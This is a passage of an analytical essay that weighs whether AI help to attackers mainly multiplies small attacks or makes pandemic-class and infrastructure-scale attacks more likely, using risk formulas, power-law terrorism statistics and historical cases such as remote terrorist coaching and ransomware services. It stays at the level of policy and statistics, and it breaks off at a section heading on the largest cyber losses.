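# Does AI make catastrophic attacks more likely, or only small attacks more common?

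## Frequency, severity and the two views of what AI adds

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain scientific papers, write software and help users work out why an experiment failed. People who want to do harm can use the same abilities. Much of the concern is about biological attacks, which involve releasing a pathogen or toxin, and cyberattacks, which involve breaking into or disabling computer systems.

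Most writers accept that AI gives some attackers some help, but they disagree about what that help would produce. Suppose AI tools let a hundred more people carry out small attacks, such as a poisoning or the theft of a small company's data, that each hurt a handful of victims. Police, hospitals and insurers would have more work, but of a kind they already know. Now suppose the tools instead gave one person the ability to start an epidemic. That epidemic may kill more people than the hundred small attacks combined, even though it would count as only one incident.

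### The terms

Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that AI gives a person beyond what other tools, such as the internet, already provide. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could have found the textbook. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses open documents, search engines and ordinary software as the baseline, and its literature review found few experiments that measure uplift.

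Frequency is the number of attacks per year. Severity is the harm one successful attack does, measured in deaths or money. Expected harm is the average harm per year, which depends on how many people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does.

A limited attack stays within one place, one organisation or a small group of victims. A pandemic-class attack is a biological attack that starts a self-sustaining epidemic and kills at least 10,000 or 100,000 people, depending on the study. The closest equivalent in computing is an infrastructure-scale attack, which disables services that a region or thousands of organisations depend on. When attacks of this size become more likely, for whatever reason, the distribution of harm has a thicker tail. For example, a change from one epidemic attack in 200 years to one in 100 thickens the tail, even though almost every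 year still passes without one.

If a few enormous events account for most of the expected harm, a small increase in their yearly probability can outweigh a large rise in small attacks. The choice of safeguards also depends on which kind of attack AI makes more likely. Many minor offenders call for policing and better-defended targets, while a small added chance of an epidemic can justify strict limits on what a model will tell anyone. AI developers have set capability thresholds with the risk of an epidemic in mind.

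### Wider access and a higher ceiling

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished two kinds of AI tool by what each does for an attacker. Language models combine knowledge from many sources, explain it in terms a non-expert can follow and point out things the user did not know to ask about. They could also help troubleshoot failed experiments. On his account, they mainly let more people do what experts can already do, which is the access effect.

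Biological design tools learn from biological data and help researchers design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink expected them to help mainly skilled users, and to increase the worst harm those users could do, to the point of creating pathogens more damaging than any found in nature. He also thought that more predictable weapons might attract states, which have had military reasons to avoid biological weapons. This is the ceiling effect, in which AI lets the most capable actors do what nobody could do before.

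| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | A small number of actors can cause large-scale harm | More people gain the abilities that exist today |
| **With design tools** | The worst possible harm rises | The worst possible harm rises, and more people can reach it |

He qualified both claims. Design tools might also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing. He still thought an attack with a designed pathogen was improbable, because few people want such a thing and the design would take skill, time and money even with AI. He called the risks largely speculative. Even if AI gave no practical help, he noted, making a laboratory feat look achievable could lead more people to attempt it, which would raise the chance that one of them succeeds.

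Sandbrink's paper predates today's general models. His leading example was GPT-4, and the design tools of 2023 could make only fairly simple proteins with single functions. He foresaw that the two kinds of tool might converge, with a language model operating the design tool for its user or becoming better at design than the tool. Stephanie Batalis reviewed the tools of autumn 2023 in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and judged that such chatbot "interpreters" could not yet make up for a beginner's lack of expertise.

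Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that the line between the tools had begun to blur by 2026. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the publication that he expects AI agents to use a suite of specialised biology tools and explain the results in ordinary language. But the article's reporter, who holds a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could do little with the results. The pairing of one tool with one effect is nonetheless a weaker guide than it was in 2023, though the two effects remain distinct. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, drew much the same distinction in October 2026, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.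 He spoke of AI giving unsophisticated actors more capability, and of "a second and different risk", that it could generate pathogens nobody has seen before.

### The view that AI mostly adds limited attacks

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Abi Olvera argues that mass harm takes a long series of steps, and that help with some of them does not make the others easier. She grants that a language model helps with research and planning, but most of the remaining work is physical. It requires equipment that breaks down, materials that spoil and laboratory skills that take years to acquire, and a clandestine group cannot call a service technician. A new pathogen would be harder still, because the data needed to determine whether it works do not exist until someone runs the experiments.

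Olvera calculates that if each of the seven steps in the chain has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is less than 1%. The result depends heavily on which steps AI improves. Perfect help with a single step would double the chance, to about 1.6%, while raising every step from 50% to 70% would increase it tenfold, to about 8%. Her conclusion therefore depends more on the claim that AI cannot help much with most of the steps than on the number of steps.

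That claim is partly about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people do not write down or cannot put into words. Sandbrink expected AI to help little with the muscle memory of laboratory work. He was less sure about undocumented adjustments that an expert could describe if asked, and about knowledge scattered across several specialisms, because a good AI assistant might supply both. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a reprint from the Economist, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale stresses the gap between theory and practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, adds that novices who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

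Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, takes a similar view of today's chatbots. He told the *New York Times* that they have had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to a Greek-language account of the newspaper's analysis on enikos.gr. He thinks that models built for biological research could change this.

These arguments give reasons why large attacks should stay rare, but none of them alone predicts more small ones. That prediction also depends on what an unskilled person with some help would try. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports, citing the Guardian, that experts expect attempts with existing agents and toxins. Batalis expected the same of novices, with or without AI. An attack with a toxin usually stays limited because toxins do not pass from one victim to the next. But some existing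 agents are contagious, and the forecast leaves open how large an attack with one of those would be.

Attacks also require a motive. Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks have stayed extremely rare. Batalis told the publication that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use such a weapon. If attacks are rare partly because few people want to carry them out, giving more people the skills might change little.

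### The view that AI opens mass harm to more people

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a less reassuring explanation for the rarity of attacks by experts. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, he argues, and people who have one may tend to lack the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character, a promising career and a great deal to lose. Someone who wants to kill at random seldom has the patience or the training. On this view, biologists' good record is weak evidence of what would happen if everybody else gained their abilities. The computer scientist Bill Joy had voiced a similar fear about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics 25 years earlier, and Amodei takes the title of his section, "a surprising and terrible empowerment", from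 him.

Amodei argues that AI would break that protective link by raising a disturbed loner to the level of a trained virologist. He imagines a model that works like technical support, guiding a person of average ability through a complicated process for weeks or months and correcting mistakes along the way. He also says AI may raise the ceiling by enabling people who already have expertise to cause destruction on a larger scale than before. He therefore asserts both of Sandbrink's effects, but gives most of his attention to access.

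He cites Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements, which showed substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He adds that models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and the essay doesn't give the starting probability. If that probability is very small, it would still be very small after doubling. In Olvera's seven-step example, perfect help with one step would double the chance of success. She and Amodei could agree on that figure and still disagree about the danger, because he multiplies it by a large number of possible attackers and by casualties that he puts at potentially millions.

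The size of that population is the weak point, and Amodei comes close to conceding it. The best objection he knows of is that bad actors may not use what AI makes possible, because the work is slow, could infect the attacker, and offers little to someone with fantasies of armed combat. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists have shown plenty of patience, and that even a very rare motive has to appear only once. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He claims that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years, but he does not estimate how many of those people would try.

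RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) likewise argues that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have fallen. It opens with a 2023 briefing for officials next to the White House, where Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes. They held ingredients for a deadly pandemic, and by his account a chatbot had supplied the recipe. But someone would still have had to assemble the contents properly, a step Olvera calls hard.

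Others expect the worst harm to come from people who are already capable. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Digi24 quotes from the Guardian, points to organisations that have the scientists and laboratories they need. AI amplifies their expertise and does not have to substitute for it. The experts in that analysis consider this the more immediate danger. Even if Olvera is right about novices, one could still expect catastrophic attacks to become more likely for this reason.

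### Biology and cyber

Another view is that the answer differs between biology and computing. Amodei holds this view. He writes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, and he expects them to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems. They worry him less than biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders who invest have some hope of keeping up. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise the response to it. McCallum drew a similar contrast in his speech, but about timing. He said AI is already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, whereas the misuse that concerns him most, for biological weapons, is "not yet realised".

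Two attempts to model cyber harm lean towards the view that AI adds more to the frequency of attacks than to their severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sorts attacks into tiers and estimates what a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic system with strong hacking abilities, would add to each. It assumes more attempts and a higher success rate in the lower tiers. It assumes the model would add very little to the kind of operations that states run, because these need rare access to the target, long concealment and strategic intent. The modellers chose this assumption as an input, so it reflects their belief and is not evidence for it.

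*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "volume uplift", meaning more attacks, from "target uplift", meaning that attackers who used to hit small victims can take on larger and better-defended ones. In its models, the number of attacks generally rises, but it falls for the most sophisticated espionage. Target uplift can also make cyber harm more severe, even if no one invents a new kind of attack.

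Some people think the gap between the fields is temporary. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) reports that an AI safety expert warned in the Financial Times of a coming "'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", a reference to the Mythos model's ability to find vulnerabilities in most software.

### Why access and severity are not opposites

Even if AI mainly helps novices, it could make catastrophic attacks more likely, because wider access can affect severity as well as frequency. The starting point in Sandbrink's table already includes a few actors who can cause large-scale harm. If language models give that existing ability to more people, large-scale attacks become more likely even though the ceiling on harm hasn't risen.

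As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people could start an epidemic with an existing pathogen, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any given year. The expected rate would be one attack every thousand years. If AI raised the number of people with this ability to a million, and they were just as likely to use it, the expected rate would rise to one every ten years. Attacks of that size would be a hundred times as frequent, even though no pathogen had become worse and the largest possible attack was no larger.

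If the argument about hard steps is right, the same calculation gives a smaller increase in risk. Suppose the experts succeed whenever they try, while 99 in every 100 newcomers who try fail at some step. The 990,000 newcomers then add about as much risk as the 10,000 experts, and the rate of epidemics rises from once in a thousand years to roughly once in five hundred. If the newcomers never complete all the steps, they add no epidemics, only failed attempts and whatever smaller attacks they turn to instead. If Amodei is right that unskilled people are more willing to kill than virologists are, the newcomers' share of the risk goes back up.

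The worst possible attack can become more severe without catastrophic attacks becoming much more likely. If a state laboratory could design a worse pathogen but never makes or releases one, the number of attacks each year stays the same.

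## How more attacks or worse attacks change expected harm

To compare wider access with a higher ceiling, one has to express both in the same unit, such as deaths a year. Risk modellers do this by sorting attacks into types and multiplying three numbers for each type:

*Expected harm = the sum, over all types of attack, of N × P × h*

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the average harm per successful attack. If there were 200 attempts a year at one type of attack, one in ten succeeded and each success killed five people, that type would kill 100 people a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the formula to both fields, counting cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits N into the number of people who would attempt an attack and the number of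 attempts each makes. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. Because the three numbers are multiplied, modest changes compound. If AI raised each number by half, expected harm would more than triple.

P is easy to misjudge when an attack has many steps. Olvera multiplied seven separate 50% chances. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead uses the chance that each step works given that all the earlier ones have, because a team that clears one laboratory stage probably has skills that help with the next. Suppose one attacker in ten has a 90% chance at each of seven steps, and the other nine have a 10% chance. The average chance per step is 18%, and multiplying seven of those averages gives about six in a million. But nearly half of the skilled attackers would complete all seven steps, so almost 5% of all attackers would succeed. A model that averages skilled and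 unskilled attackers together can therefore be badly wrong.

Expected harm is an average, and very different worlds can share the same average. A thousand deaths a year could come from a thousand separate killings every year, or from one catastrophe in a thousand years that kills a million people. The exceedance rate, which is the expected number of attacks a year whose harm is above a stated level x, separates the two:

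*Exceedance rate above x = attacks a year × the share of attacks with harm above x*

If 100 attacks succeed each year and one in a thousand of them kills more than 1,000 people, the exceedance rate for 1,000 deaths is 0.1 a year, or one attack a decade. For rare events, the yearly rate is almost equal to the probability of at least one such event in a year.

The two formulas are connected because expected harm equals the area under the falling curve that plots the exceedance rate against the level of harm. If AI raises expected harm, it must raise the curve at some levels of harm, and the dispute is about which ones. Adding one in a thousand a year to the rate barely raises the curve, but if the increase applies at every level up to 2.5 million deaths, it adds 2,500 deaths a year to expected harm.

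### Four routes to a thicker tail

AI could lead more people to attempt severe attacks, or make more of their attempts succeed. It could also increase the harm a successful attack does, for example by helping attackers take on bigger targets. Finally, it could enable attacks larger than any previously possible.

Attacks may not increase in proportion to the number of people capable of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models lone attackers who start epidemics. Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people through laboratory work and planning would increase the number who could make a virus about elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic only sevenfold. Most of the people who gain this ability in his model are not trained biologists, and he assumes that such people are less likely to try. If Amodei is right about motives, the risk would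 instead grow faster than the number of capable people.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, although those for epidemics are close to Righetti's central estimates. Suppose 100 limited attacks succeed every year and kill five people each, for a total of 500 deaths. Suppose there is also a yearly chance of 0.001 that an attack starts an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, which averages 2,500 deaths a year. Expected harm is then 3,000 deaths a year.

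AI might multiply the number of limited attacks by ten, the chance of an epidemic by seven, or the deaths in an epidemic by four. The last two factors also come from Righetti, who gets the factor of four by assuming that AI helps people find more dangerous viruses.

| | Expected deaths a year | Share of attacks that start an epidemic | Yearly chance of an attack killing over 10,000 | Yearly chance of an attack killing over 5 million |
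|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 500 + 2,500 = 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| **Ten times as many limited attacks** | 5,000 + 2,500 = 7,500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| **Seven times the chance of an epidemic** | 500 + 17,500 = 18,000 | 7 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 0 |
| **Epidemics four times as deadly** | 500 + 10,000 = 10,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Limited attacks would have to rise 31-fold, to 3,100 a year, to add as many expected deaths as the sevenfold rise in the chance of an epidemic.

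This ranking depends on the baseline chance of an epidemic, which nobody can measure directly. Making limited attacks ten times as common adds 4,500 deaths a year whatever that chance is. A sevenfold rise in the chance of an epidemic adds six times the baseline's epidemic deaths, so the two changes are equally harmful if the baseline chance is 0.03% a year, or about one epidemic in 3,300 years. Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% for lone attackers, so the break-even point is near the bottom of his range. Someone who put the baseline at one in 100,000 a year could accept the sevenfold increase and still regard limited attacks as the bigger problem. Righetti also notes that specialists have long disputed whether such calculations suit terrorism at all. They advise, among other things, keeping the models simple and using qualitative judgement alongside the numbers.

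The average number of deaths per year also differs from the number in a typical year. In the baseline, 999 years in every 1,000 have 500 deaths and no epidemic. Even if the chance of an epidemic rose sevenfold, there would be a 93% chance of having none in the next ten years. A tenfold rise in limited attacks, however, would show up in the statistics within a year. A few years without an epidemic are therefore only weak evidence against a higher risk of catastrophe.

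### Two meanings of "tail"

Some people who argue about whether AI thickens the tail mean the share of attacks that are catastrophic, and others mean the number of catastrophic attacks a year. One can rise while the other falls.

If limited attacks rise tenfold in the worked example, the yearly chance of an epidemic stays the same and more people die. But the share of attacks that start an epidemic falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and the average deaths per attack fall from 30 to 7.5, so an analyst could truthfully report that attacks had become milder and less often catastrophic. Conversely, if police stopped half of the limited attacks, the share that start an epidemic would double, although nobody would be in more danger.

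A falling share is therefore not evidence that the risk of catastrophe has fallen. To tell whether it has, we need the exceedance rate at more than one level of harm. If epidemics became four times as deadly, the chance of an attack killing more than 10,000 people would stay at 0.1%, but the chance of one killing more than five million would rise from zero to 0.1%. A study that only counted how often attacks kill more than 10,000 people would miss this change.

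### More attacks from the same distribution

The worked example treats limited attacks and epidemics as separate kinds, so adding one never adds the other. Many real attacks can't be separated this way, because a bomb or malicious software may do little damage or a great deal, depending on the target and luck. If attack sizes form a continuum, an increase in the number of attacks also brings larger ones.

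Statisticians often describe such a continuum with a power law, in which the share of events above a size x falls as x to the power −a. A smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 1.4, which is about what researchers have measured for deadly terrorist attacks, events above a given size become 25 times as rare when that size rises tenfold. (Papers often quote a + 1, here 2.4, as the exponent.)

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a short argument for how the largest event grows with the number of events. The largest of n events is typically of a size that one event in n exceeds. If size is measured in multiples of the smallest event, and the fraction of events larger than x is x^−a, then the largest event is typically n^(1/a). With k times as many events, the largest is typically k^(1/a) times as big, which is about five times for k = 10 and a = 1.4.

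If 1,000 attacks each kill at least ten people and a = 1.4, the worst would typically kill about 1,400. Among 10,000 such attacks, the worst would typically kill about 7,200. The toll of the worst attack rises because more attacks create more chances for an exceptional one, even if the attackers are no more capable.

The exceedance rate at any level of harm is proportional to the number of attacks, so ten times as many attacks means ten times as many that kill more than 1,000 people. If every attack in this distribution instead did four times as much harm, the rate above any high level would rise about sevenfold, because 4 to the power 1.4 is about 7.

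In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated the chance of at least one terrorist attack in the decade 2012–2021 that killed 2,749 people or more, the reported toll in New York on 11 September 2001. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 and fitted three curves to the larger ones. One was a power law, and the other two, a stretched exponential and a log-normal, fall off faster at extreme sizes. They made a separate estimate from each curve, and statistical tests could not establish which fitted best.

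| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **400** | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| **2,000** | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| **10,000** | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The choice of curve matters a good deal, but on all three, more attacks make a very large one much more likely. Clauset and Woodard assume the distribution of sizes stays the same however many attacks there are. They accept that this is unlikely to hold in the long run, partly because technology changes. AI is one such change and could make the added attacks smaller or larger than past ones.

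The view that AI only makes attacks more frequent is therefore coherent only if the added attacks come from a group with a thinner tail than existing attackers. Suppose 100 attacks a year follow a power law with a = 1.4. An attack at least 100 times the minimum size then happens about once in six years. If AI adds 900 attacks a year with the same exponent, there will be about three such attacks every two years. If the added attacks instead have a = 2.5, they raise the rate of these large attacks by only about 6%, even though they make up nine-tenths of all attacks.

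Olvera's argument about hard steps is a reason to expect this. The more AI helps with those steps, the more newcomers' attacks would resemble experts' attacks, and the weaker the premise becomes.

A rare type of attack can also account for most of the risk of a catastrophe. In Clauset and Woodard's data, attackers and targets came from different countries in only 12% of deadly attacks, but the tail for those attacks was heavy enough to more than offset their rarity. Chemical and biological attacks also had a heavy tail, but they were so rare at every size that they added little to the overall chance of a catastrophe. If AI made biological attacks more common without changing how their sizes are distributed, they would add more to that chance.

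### When a higher ceiling matters

The harm an attack can do has a maximum, because the number of people and computers is finite. Suppose the largest possible attack is 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and AI raises that to 10,000 times. The average harm per attack then rises by only about 4% if a = 1.4, but to about 2.1 times its previous level if a = 0.7.

Sorting attacks into bands by size, with attacks in each band doing ten times the harm of those in the band below, shows why. With a = 1.4, each band has one twenty-fifth as many attacks as the band below, so it contributes 40% as much total harm. Adding another band at the top therefore makes little difference. With a = 0.7, each band has one-fifth as many attacks as the band below, so it contributes twice as much total harm. The top band then contributes more than all the others combined, and a new band above it would contribute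 more than all the existing bands combined.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that a power law without a maximum has no finite average when a is 1 or less. One can still average past events, but the result is not a reliable guide to the next batch, because a single enormous event can change it completely. The article finds that the intensity of wars and of solar flares falls in this range. If harm from attacks follows this pattern, past attacks reveal little about average severity, which depends heavily on how large an attack could be.

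In a biological model, a large part of h can come from very rare events. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills, and most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Raising the ceiling makes attacks larger than the old maximum possible, even when it barely changes the average. With a = 1.4, about one attack in 16,500 would be that large, which at 100 attacks a year is one every 165 years. With a = 0.7, it would be about one in 157, or one every 1.6 years. A million deaths in one event add as much to expected deaths as a million spread over centuries. Someone who thinks the single event is worse, because a society might not recover from it, would give the ceiling more weight than its effect on expected deaths implies.

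### What the formulas leave out

The calculations so far change one number and hold the others constant, but defenders would react to a change in attacks. If limited attacks rose tenfold, victims would improve their security and police would learn what to look for, so P would probably fall. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets the help that AI gives defenders at zero. It acknowledges that this exaggerates the harm most for phishing and other common, low-value attacks, where it considers defensive AI most mature. Clauset and Woodard's data already reflect past prevention, because the database includes only attacks that took place, but their forecasts don't account for any new response. Defenders get far more practice against attacks that happen every week than against an attack that has never happened, so leaving out their response may overstate the rise in limited attacks more than the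 rise in epidemics. Preparations such as vaccines and early detection can still reduce the harm an epidemic does.

Attackers also switch methods. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that an attacker can complete some stages of a biological attack by any of several routes. The chance of passing such a stage is 1 minus the chance that every route fails. With three independent routes that each have a 20% chance of working, the attacker gets through 49% of the time. Blocking one of them still leaves a 36% chance, whereas blocking the only route through a stage would stop the attack. A model that includes only one route will therefore underestimate P and overestimate what a safeguard achieves. Attackers may also switch to another type of attack, such as from an epidemic to a poisoning, which lowers N for the first type and raises it for the second.

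A single attack can also hit many victims at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a breach costing $1 million, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. If the breaches are independent, about ten companies suffer one in a typical year, and a year with thirty would be extraordinary. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 companies depend on the same software, and that once a century, on average, an attacker finds a flaw that exposes them all. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of $1 billion. An AI system that found flaws in widely used software could make very large losses more likely in this way, even if no single company's chance of a breach went up.

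## What past attacks show about capability and severity

Terrorist groups have differed greatly in manpower and experience, and several earlier technologies have let beginners use skilled attackers' methods. Both histories offer some evidence on whether more capable attackers strike more often or do more harm each time. The data are better for terrorism than for cybercrime, because deaths are hard to hide and many companies never report a breach.

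### Small and large attacks on one curve

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and mid-2006. They kept the 10,878 that killed or injured someone, because these seemed most likely to have been recorded. A power law (a = 1.38) fitted the attacks that killed at least 12 people. The average deadly attack killed about four people, and the worst killed 2,749. They found no statistical break between common attacks and rare disasters, and concluded that major attacks need no special explanation.

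They also took a model that uses a country's politics and economy to predict how many attacks it suffers, and used it to predict deaths per attack. It never predicted ten or more deaths. The conditions that make attacks frequent were therefore poor predictors of how deadly an attack would be.

It is less clear whether large attacks become more common when small ones do. Clauset and his co-authors inferred that minor attacks had become more common while major ones had not, which would be a precedent for the view that AI adds mainly limited attacks. They counted an attack as major if it was above the size at which the power law began to fit. The average gap between such attacks was 6.9 days in 1977–1997 and 5.3 days in 1998–2006, a difference well within the normal variation. But the size threshold was higher in the later period. If attacks above the higher threshold were as common as attacks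 above the lower one had been, then attacks above the lower one must have been at least as common as before, and probably more common. The database also began to cover domestic attacks fully only in 1998, which makes the two periods hard to compare.

A count of attacks above a fixed death toll, however, shows that large attacks rose along with small ones. Clauset and Woodard found that deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, while the share that killed ten or more people stayed near 8%. At that share, attacks of this size would have risen from about 15 a year to about 295. Much of the increase came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so it is weak evidence about the spread of skill. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019), which analyzed 13 years of attacks in cities, found that deaths grew because there were more of the slower attacks with higher casualties.

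The type of weapon matters too. In the 2007 study, explosives and firearms accounted for 87% of the attacks with casualties, and chemical and biological weapons for only 19 attacks. Those 19 had the heaviest tail of any weapon type (a = 0.5), but the 1995 release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway accounts for about 96% of their recorded casualties. Clauset and colleagues note that the database overstates the casualties from that attack. The other 18 attacks averaged about 11 casualties each, so the estimate of the tail depends almost entirely on the Tokyo attack.

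Attacks can also become more severe without attackers becoming more technically skilled. In the same data, suicide attacks with explosives caused an average of 41 casualties, compared with 14 for other attacks with explosives. The suicide attackers differed from the others in their willingness to die.

### What groups do as they gain people and experience

*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) tested whether groups attack more often or more severely over their lifetimes. The study linked 10,335 attacks between 1968 and 2008 to 910 groups and ordered each group's attacks by date to compare groups at the same stage. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth, and 21 days after its 25th.

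Deaths per attack did not rise with a group's experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed an average of 5.1. The correlation between experience and severity was −0.024, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clauset and Gleditsch concluded that experienced groups kill more people in total because they attack more often, and that an attack by an inexperienced group is just as likely to be extremely severe as one by an experienced group.

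They explain this by the supply of labour. Attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that plan their own attacks in parallel, so the group attacks more often even though no cell works faster. They thought even cyberterrorism would be hard to mass-produce "without advances in general artificial intelligence". If AI can now do some of the planning that used to require a cell, groups could attack more often without recruiting, but this mechanism would not make their attacks deadlier.

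The evidence on group size is thinner, because only 80 groups had both a size estimate, accurate to roughly a factor of ten, and at least two deadly attacks in the period. Larger groups attacked at shorter intervals, but their worst attacks were not significantly deadlier after accounting for the number and timing of attacks. A second analysis, of 167 groups, found that those with more attacks had somewhat deadlier worst attacks, but the larger number of attacks could by itself explain this. The results also exclude the roughly 70% of attacks in the database that were not linked to a known group.

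Other researchers have found that severity does rise with capability. In *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014) looked at what groups did before an attack that killed 21 or more people. Such attacks were 3.5% of the total but caused half of all deaths. Beforehand, the groups attacked more often and killed more people per attack. Groups that never carried out an attack of that size did not show this pattern. Both findings can be true, because an average over hundreds of groups can stay flat while a few of them escalate.

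Organised attackers also tend to be deadlier than individuals. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010 and found that organisations' attacks were generally far more lethal than those by other actors. The United States was the exception, which Phillips attributes to strong counterterrorism that makes organised plots difficult. An article in War on the Rocks cites research by Ramón Spaaij in which attacks by lone terrorists killed an average of 0.62 people, compared with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries.

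The reason may be that people in a group can specialise, learn from each other and recover from failures. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns AI models that anyone can download, treats organisational capacity as a limit on what attackers can attempt, however skilled any one of them is. If so, an AI system that does the work of several specialists might raise that limit for a lone attacker. On Spaaij's averages, however, bringing lone attackers up to the average for all attackers would less than triple the deaths per attack, and nearly all of their attacks would still be limited.

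### Earlier ways of spreading attack skills

Growth and experience are only rough stand-ins for the expert help that AI offers people who have no group to learn from. Online manuals are a closer parallel. In 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language magazine with instructions for supporters abroad, and Islamic State later published similar instructions in *Rumiyah*. The two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had drawn on *Inspire*, and their attack killed three people and injured more than 260. It shows that written instructions could help untrained people cause many injuries, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

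Researchers disagree about the manuals' overall effect. Conway, Parker and Looney report that many academics think online magazines help lone attackers, while sceptics doubt that people can learn skills such as bomb-making from a text. Olvera and Amodei have the same dispute about tacit knowledge. *Exploring the role of instructional material in AQAP's Inspire* argues that the groups themselves understand that instructions are of little use unless readers first accept the groups' worldview.

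Islamic State went further and coached supporters remotely. From about 2014, planners in Syria used encrypted messages to help recruits in other countries choose targets, answer their questions and keep up their resolve. This resembles the patient, step-by-step help that Amodei fears from AI, although a human planner could manage only a few recruits at once. Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens and Seamus Hughes, who study extremism at George Washington University, counted 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, and found that at least eight involved contact with such planners.

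Most of the coached attacks that went ahead were small. The two men who killed a priest near Rouen in July 2016 had been in touch with a French recruiter in Syria. By contrast, the team that killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015 included men who had trained and fought in Syria. This fits the view that remote advice is a poor substitute for practice, but the Paris attackers also had more people, money and weapons, which could also explain the difference.

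Coaching sometimes led people to attempt larger attacks. Australian police said that in 2017 an Islamic State controller had components sent to two brothers in Sydney and guided them in preparing a bomb for a passenger aircraft. The bomb never got onto the plane, but the plot could have killed hundreds of people if it had worked, so death counts alone understate the effect of coaching.

The nearest parallel in computing is ransomware as a service. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Developers rent it to "affiliates", who break into networks and share the ransom with the developers, so affiliates do not need to write the software. The US Department of Justice said in 2024 that one such service, LockBit, had attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and collected at least $500 million. That averages about $200,000 per victim, which is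 typical of numerous, limited attacks.

But the same business model has produced attacks that disrupted major infrastructure. In May 2021, an attack with software from a service called DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In February 2024, an affiliate of another service broke into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country lost a way of getting paid, and the attack cost the parent company about $3 billion that year. The damage spread so widely because thousands of other companies depended on Change Healthcare, not because the attackers had invented a more powerful kind of software.

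When the number of attackers grows, their gains do not always grow too. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid ransomware gangs $1.25 billion in 2023 but about $814 million in 2024, as police disrupted major gangs and more victims refused to pay. Ransom payments are a poor measure of harm, however, because repairs and lost business can cost many times the ransom.

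### The largest cyber losses

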